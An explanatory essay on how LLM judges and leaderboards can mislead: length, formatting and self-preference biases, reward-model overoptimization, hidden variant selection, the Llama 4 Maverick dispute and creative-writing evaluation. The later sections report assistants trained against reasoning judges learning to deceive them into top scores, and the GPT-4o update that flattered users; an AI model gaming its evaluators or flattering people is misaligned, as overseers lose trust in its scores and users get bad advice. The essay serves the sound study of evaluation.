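Judges often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, since it has room for more useful detail, but giving credit for length itself is a bias. In the Guardian experiment, the longer of two first drafts won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. To isolate length, Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for revision until it was within 10% of a set target. The longer summary then won 57%, so most of its advantage disappeared, though the revisions may also have changed the content.

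Current models also tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, controlling for which model wrote it.

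This is an association, and the longer answers may well have been more complete. But completeness can't explain why some judges still gave long answers high scores when researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions, a result Ansari and colleagues cite from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026). In their audit of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

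The best-known case is AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo serves as both judge and baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, gave the baseline model different instructions about length. The model had a win rate of 22.9% against its own standard answers when asked to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when asked to give as much detail as possible, a difference of 41 points. Asking for detail added 14 points over the standard prompt, which scores 50% by definition.

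Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model + length + question)))

The model term represents how strong the model is compared with the baseline, and the question term accounts for some questions being harder than others. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted formula gives a new win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been equally long.

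Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length term 0.4 and the question term zero on a typical question. The formula gives a win rate of 64.6% with the length term and 55.0% without it. The correction removes only the part of the lead that the regression attributes to length.

With the correction, the three results for GPT-4 Turbo became much closer:

| Instruction | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
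|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised the scores of models that wrote short answers. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged about two thirds of the baseline's length, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the LLM judge had valued length more than Arena's voters did.

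The correction works only if the formula can separate length from quality. A developer could exploit it by cutting nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this, the shortened answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled one of 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary one. Length can also affect the corrected rate when no one is trying to exploit it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long its instructions told it to write.

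### Formatting

Headings, bold type and lists make an answer easier to scan, but they can also make it look better organised than it is. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests.

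Arena's operators responded with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the ratings: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + style)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. The style term adds up the differences between the two answers on the four features, each multiplied by a coefficient estimated from the votes. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as tiny between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but large between answers of 40 and 20. The ratings use only the strengths.

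Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for formatting ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. For two equally strong models, one unit of length difference on the formula's scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and one unit of any formatting feature raises it to less than 51%. The features overlap, however. If the formula leaves length out, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The adjustment moved some models a long way:

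| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length and formatting can be part of quality. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps, and a maths answer that shows its working is longer than one that doesn't. If a new model wins because it gives better explanations, style control may attribute part of that gain to length and remove it. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said that randomised trials would be needed to resolve it. A gain that disappears under style control coincided with a change in style, but users may still have benefited from it, so it makes sense to report ratings both with and without style control.

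A more direct test changes the formatting and keeps the words the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* with 20 scientific claims and seven LLM judges, and only 2.9% of the verdicts changed. That is reassuring, but the claims were single sentences, which have much less room for formatting than a full answer does.

### Self-preference

A judge that often picks its own model's answers may be biased, or the answers may be better. In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges together also put its answers first 69% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%, but it may still have favored them, since the other judges ranked them even lower.

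To separate bias from quality, Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, that model's self-preference is two places. All eight judges showed self-preference, averaging 1.22 places and ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

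Judges also favour related models. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers by smaller models from those families, so no judge saw its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available credit, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge favoured Yi's answers by the same 7.6 points, even though it gave them less than half the credit (49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other judges). The average gain over the four families was 6.7 points. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points.

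Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, it fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. Familiar wording is a more likely cause. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family as to other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, because good writing may also be more predictable to a judge.

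*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the wording matters. When models made selections instead of writing text, self-preference disappeared if the judges did not know whose selections they were. Judges still gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

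Some apparent self-preference is poor judging. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and will then often choose its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a correct one, and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Only the 19-point difference is self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. On average across the experiments, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

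The same problem could affect the medical results, because Ansari and colleagues had no answer key and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A judge that is wrong about a drug dose would approve the same wrong dose in its own answer. Whatever the cause, the win rate would overstate the model's quality.

The usual remedy is to use judges from other model families, or a panel drawn from several. This removes the direct advantage but not preferences the families share, such as for long answers or for AI writing in general. In Awuni and colleagues' comparisons, a panel with one judge related to a candidate gave a different result from a panel balanced across the four families 18.5% of the time. Averaging over both answer orders can also hide the bias, because it turns every pair whose verdict reverses with the order into a tie. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family effect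 was 21 points instead of 6.7, though those pairs were not a random sample.

### Human voters

People have some of the same biases. AlpacaEval did not at first correct for length because its human judges favoured longer answers too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and LLM judges answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reader can see at a glance that an answer is short or badly written, but has to know the facts or look them up to notice that it is wrong.

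Judges also tend to favour a positive tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of answers in Arena battles. Very positive answers, which were enthusiastic and encouraging, beat neutral answers 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. After a correction for tone, emoji and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Unlike Wu and Aji's study, this analysis shows only a correlation, since the more cheerful answers may also have been better. Users may also want a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena suggests is because some users ask a model to insult them for fun.

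Chen and colleagues trained a simple program to predict human votes from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 67.4% of the human votes on pairs of MT-Bench answers. People may have voted partly on appearance, or better models may have written longer and tidier answers. Either way, an LLM judge's agreement with these voters should be compared with about 67%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

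Trying to remove one surface clue can create another. RewardBench, a widely used test of automatic judges, contains pairs of answers with one labelled as better. Its makers tried to keep the better answers from being longer, and as a result, a judge that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the pairs.

### Does the score measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. A judge that ignores position, length and formatting could still lack it. For example, a judge could give every answer seven out of ten, and its scores wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A valid judge has to change its verdict when, and only when, an edit changes the answer's quality.

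Chen and colleagues tested both requirements on scientific claims that might overstate their evidence. Some of their edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others made a claim broader, by changing "some patients" to "all patients" for example, or stronger, by changing "may help" to "helps". Three people checked whether each edit changed how much was claimed. The seven judges graded the claims, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits.

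On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after only 56.1% of those. The judges changed their verdict more often when an edit broadened a claim (38.3%) than when it strengthened one (26.2%), and least often when it removed a cautious word such as "may" (21.0%). An assistant that became overconfident could therefore keep its score with these judges. The study provides little evidence about length, because the three people could not agree on whether padding changed a claim and the researchers left those edits out. It covers one kind of quality and mostly small, inexpensive judges, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

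*Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment (how well a model behaves as its developers intend).

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether splitting quality into several criteria makes a judge's verdict more meaningful. It used Arena-Hard Auto, a test built from 500 difficult Arena prompts. Four LLM judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If the criteria measure distinct things, a long and thorough answer should do well on completeness and badly on conciseness. But the correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. Although some correlation is natural because a strong model tends to be good at several things, values this high suggest that the judges mostly scored each criterion by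 their general impression of the answer.

The overall verdict often didn't follow from the five scores either. Feuer and colleagues fitted formulas that predicted each judge's verdict from its own scores, allowing the criteria to have different weights and to interact. The formulas left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it judged without first reasoning step by step. Converting the verdicts into Arena-style ratings still produced a very stable ranking, so the problem can't be seen from the ranking alone. A reported gain on all five criteria of such a rubric may be evidence of only one improvement, possibly in something other than those criteria.

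## Can a win rate rise while the answers get worse?

A win rate can rise while the answers get worse, most often because a developer has used the judge to train or choose the model as well as to test it. A small bias in the judge does limited harm when the judge only compares finished answers, but a model trained on the judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Its answers may then be very different from the ones people used to check the judge.

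Suppose a judge gives an undeserved perfect mark to one answer in 1,000 and scores the rest correctly. A tester who checks the judge on 500 answers will probably find no mistakes. But if a program generates 1,000 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, 63% of prompts will have at least one answer with an undeserved perfect mark. If good answers rarely earn a perfect mark, the judge will have misjudged most of the answers the program keeps, even though it scores 99.9% of all answers correctly.

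### The rise and fall of real quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a judge's score can drift from the quality it is meant to measure. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, a judge that outputs only a number, in place of people. It picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then used one of the smaller models to improve an assistant's answers and recorded the scores from both it and the large model.

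They did this with reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and a training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the judge picks the best of n answers from the unchanged model.

With both methods, the small judge's score kept rising, while the large judge's score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large judge's score closely followed this formula:

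score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model usually writes. The constant α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains disappear. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the large judge's score would peak at 1.00 when the small judge picked from about 150 answers, and fall to 0.66 when it picked from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

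Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike any in the small judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge learns to reward length. The assistant then writes answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the judge can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, then on average half of any gain in the score is real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never go down.

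Larger judges and more training data gave better results. Penalising the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour did not raise its best score from the large judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train on preferences without a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their assistants were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

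### Judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. Their trusted judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scored answers to train smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

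Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and they reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three small assistants by reinforcement learning, and had gpt-oss-120b score the assistants' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most of the assistants trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

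Both scores rose with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned. The trusted judge's score improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the assistants had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users had asked. Judged by scores alone, the training would have looked successful.

The deception also worked on a public test. Arena-Hard-V2 has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly on technical subjects, and Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They entered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they had trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. These were its win rates beside those of o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, and a much larger Llama model tuned by Nvidia:

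| Model | Creative writing | Creative writing, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained with the judge | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| o3 | 89.3% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 86.8% |
| Llama 70B, tuned by Nvidia | 31.8% | 36.4% | 8.7% | 8.2% |

The margin of error on the 99.2% was only 0.4 points, so a larger test would not have exposed the problem. Correcting for style would not have exposed it either, since the small model still ranked second on the list, just behind o3. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025. Newer judges may be harder to fool, but a developer would have to train against them to find out.

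Testing the judges on ordinary answers did not predict what would happen in training. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and which they report on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with trusted judge | Trusted judge's score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
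| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained to imitate the trusted judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate it | 85.9 | Rose, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate it | 89.3 | Rose, through deception |

The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b itself, and it still led to the familiar failure. Two judges with almost the same agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, led to opposite results. None of the five judges produced an assistant with trustworthy high scores.

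A judge that copies another's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, which could explain why an answer that fools the small judge fools the large one too. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in training the judges.

### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also exploit a judge without training against it, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames, and developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 of these models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

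LMArena, now called Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that every developer could test as many variants as the platform had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also argued that a good test should help developers find their best model.

The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer could gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena objected that these figures depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

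Luck alone can produce a gain close to LMArena's estimate. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a margin of error of ±10 points, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 10 points too high on average. A model rated 10 points above another is expected to win only 51.4% of the votes between them, but 10 points can move a model up several places among Arena's closely ranked top models. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap was within the margin of error, but a developer who published only the higher score would have benefited from that error.

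Collecting new votes removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't remove real differences in how well the variants suit Arena's voters. If one of 27 variants has a more cheerful tone and voters like it, its lead will last however many people vote. Whether that variant is better for the model's other users depends on how closely their needs match the voters' taste.

Training on Arena's prompts may have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out that an LLM judges the answers in Arena-Hard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

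Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so they can't correct for it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies tend to get the same questions right, which makes it less likely that one of them leads by luck. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants count for as much as 5 to 19 independent ones. A lead over a rival must normally exceed 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test, but the best of 27 such variants would need a lead of about 2.3 to 2.8.

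Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on exam-style questions. In 391 pairs, the data did not support the higher-ranked model's lead, even assuming its developer had tested only one version. One of the other three leads would also be unsupported if the developer had tried as few as three variants.

### Llama 4 Maverick

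The best-known dispute over an Arena score concerned Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of the model reached second place on Arena. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the one that developers could download.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reported that the released version ranked well behind the leading models on Arena.

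Meta had labelled the model "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Voters preferred the experimental model's answers, and may have done so sincerely, but their votes provided little evidence about the model that Meta had released.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, if a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score stays "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. The April 2026 version requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

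The written promise addresses the Maverick problem, but a developer can still test several variants and release the best one exactly as tested. The new votes correct for luck, but readers still don't learn how many variants lost. Willison criticised Arena's initial response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* for passing over this point, since the losing variants' scores would help people judge how well a developer builds models.

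Arena's business has meanwhile grown quickly. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid service, AI Evaluations, which gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of user feedback, reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's news report on the funding, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena presents itself as a neutral third party and has added a ranking based partly on whether models falsely claim to have finished a task.

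The service gives developers detailed information about what Arena's voters like, which can help them fix real weaknesses but also tune a model to those voters. None of this is evidence that Arena favours its customers in the ranking.

### When users prefer the worse version

OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users after it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

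OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before the release had mostly looked good. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of users who still have the old one, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

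The A/B test gave little protection against worse answers because it relied on much the same kind of user feedback as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test even if its advice is bad, however many users take part.

Timing probably made this worse, because people can rate an answer before they know how its advice turns out. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has given no figures for the user tests or for the increase in sycophancy, and the explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI itself, so it is hard to tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

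### Defences and their limits

The most obvious defence is to keep the final judge and its prompts out of training, and this works against the simpler failures. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, and in Liu and colleagues' runs with judges that did not reason, the training judge's scores rose steadily, but scores from a judge outside the training loop fell and exposed the problem.

The deception carries over to some kinds of task much better than to others. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama model with a judge that scored one answer at a time, then tested the model on Arena-Hard-V2, which uses different prompts and has GPT-4.1 compare two answers. Without style control, the model still won 85.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, but only 34.4% of those on the hard prompts. A developer who had tested only creative writing could not have detected the problem from the scores.

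A separate judge also loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Each choice favours versions that this judge overrates, even if the developer never trains on its scores. The final test therefore needs a new judge as well as new prompts.

Warning the judge did not help much either. Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge, gpt-oss-120b, to give very low scores to answers written to trick it into a high score. They rewrote the instructions several times, sometimes targeting the exact deception they had found, but the judge still failed to detect it.

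Reading the answers exposed the deception. Liu and colleagues looked at more than 100 of one model's answers and found the same strategy throughout, so a handful would have been enough. Finding rarer faults takes more reading. A person who reads 100 random answers has a 99.4% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it affects 5% of answers, and a 63% chance if it affects 1%. This assumes that the reader recognises the fault, which is harder with a subtle factual error than with an answer that ignores the request. A surprising result, such as an 8-billion-parameter model beating o3, is a good reason to read more answers.

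The GPT-4o update shows that readers also need a specific question to answer. Users who only say whether they like an answer may reward flattery. A reader asked to check whether the assistant agreed with a bad plan is more likely to notice the flattery. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a release over behaviour problems even when the model's A/B tests look good.

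A second judge gives more protection if it works differently from the first. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both LLMs that judge answers by reading them, and the same sort of answer misled both. A persuasive wrong answer still fails when checked against an answer key. If a model's win rate on maths explanations rises while its share of correct answers falls, the developer has good reason to distrust the win rate. A short story has no answer key, so an independent check has to come mainly from people who read the whole story.

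## Who can tell whether creative writing has improved?

Two people can read the same story carefully and disagree about whether it is good. A developer who wants to show that a new assistant writes better fiction therefore has to decide whose opinion to measure, and that choice can determine whether the new assistant is rated better or worse than the old one.

### Two groups of readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and models received detailed prompts and produced excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, in random order and without labels, and chose which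 was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works, and did this separately for 30 of the authors.

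The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the win rates behind them. After fine-tuning, the odds ratio for quality was 5.42 with general readers, yet their predicted chance of choosing the AI excerpt was 70%. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (0.70 / 0.30) by the odds of choosing the human one (0.30 / 0.70), which amounts to squaring the odds:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

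Here p is the AI's win rate. Undoing the square gives these approximate win rates for the AI:

| Readers | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

With ordinary prompting, the experts chose the human writer's excerpt for quality almost three times out of four, while the general readers leaned towards the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. The experts' preference was modest, with an odds ratio of 1.87 (95% interval 1.16 to 3.02, or a win rate of about 52% to 63%). The AI won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result did not depend on a few who were easy to imitate.

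A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports the same reversal. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, but preferred the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. The 131 general readers preferred the AI text in both conditions. The expert shares are further from 50% than the first paper's, possibly because the two papers combine votes differently. Both papers had 28 expert readers, 50 authors and nearly the same design, so the second adds little independent confirmation.

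Both general readers and experts had to explain each choice in a few sentences. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often wrote that one excerpt was easier to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. Although both groups were answering the same question about quality, they were partly judging different things.

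Experts may also have recognised the AI's style and marked it down. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the higher Pangram scored a text's likelihood of being AI-written, the less often MFA-trained readers chose it. This link was much weaker among general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues traced about 16% of the effect to measurable features of style, mainly clichés, so the experts were partly reacting to a real weakness. The rest could reflect flaws that the measures missed or a dislike of anything that sounded like a chatbot. Fine-tuning removed the recognisable style, so the study can't fully separate improvement in the writing from the loss of signs that an AI wrote it.

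### Which readers should count?

Suppose a developer mixes the two groups into one panel. At the win rates for prompted AI, a panel of 90% general readers and 10% experts would give the AI 54% of its votes on quality, while an evenly split panel would give it 42%. Both numbers would be accurate, and the developer could call either one "readers' preference" in a press release.

Which group should judge depends on the product. An app that writes bedtime stories has to please ordinary parents, while a tool for novelists has to satisfy readers who notice clichéd imagery. The developer should choose the readers before the test and report each group's judgments separately. A gain that appears in both groups is more convincing than one that appears in a pooled average. Fine-tuning produced a gain in both groups, although the comparison with prompting is rough because the two conditions covered different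 sets of models and authors.

Readers also disagreed within each group. When general readers judged the quality of prompted excerpts, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.08. Given their 57% preference for the AI, this means two general readers agreed on about 55% of pairs, compared with 51% expected by chance. The experts' kappa was 0.41, and they agreed on roughly 77% of pairs. When the AI was fine-tuned, the experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67, while the general readers' was only 0.12.

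Low agreement among readers can reflect different tastes or careless voting. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to disagree because tastes vary. Careless voting alone could not have produced a clear average preference for the AI. To tell how much of the disagreement is taste, a tester could show readers some of the same pairs again a week later. Readers with unusual but real tastes will mostly repeat their earlier choices, unlike readers who click at random.

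Disagreement of this kind doesn't prevent a precise average, but it makes the average a poor guide to what to improve next. If a new assistant gets 57% of votes and readers hardly agree on which of its stories are better, the developer knows that slightly more readers will be pleased, but very little about which stories please them.

Expert opinion isn't a fixed standard either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred some AI texts, then interviewed them. Many had lost confidence in their own taste, and some began to question the criteria they had used. All these results concern short imitations by models from 2024, so they don't directly show whether today's assistants can sustain a plot or a character over a whole book.

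### Can an LLM judge predict what readers like?

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use an LLM judge instead. To test such a judge, they need a large collection of stories with known human preferences. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built one from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The test contains 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, with both stories in each pair answering the same prompt.

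Raw vote counts are biased toward stories posted earlier, which have longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with nearly equal votes. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular.

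The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and small open models scored between 58% and 66%. Fein and colleagues then trained their own judges on another 43,827 pairs from the same forum, and the best of these scored 78%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which often helps in mathematics, lowered its score to 72%.

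These percentages measure agreement with Reddit's voters. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. A judge could score well by learning these preferences and still misjudge a quiet literary story. Upvotes also depend on things other than the writing, such as who is online at the time.

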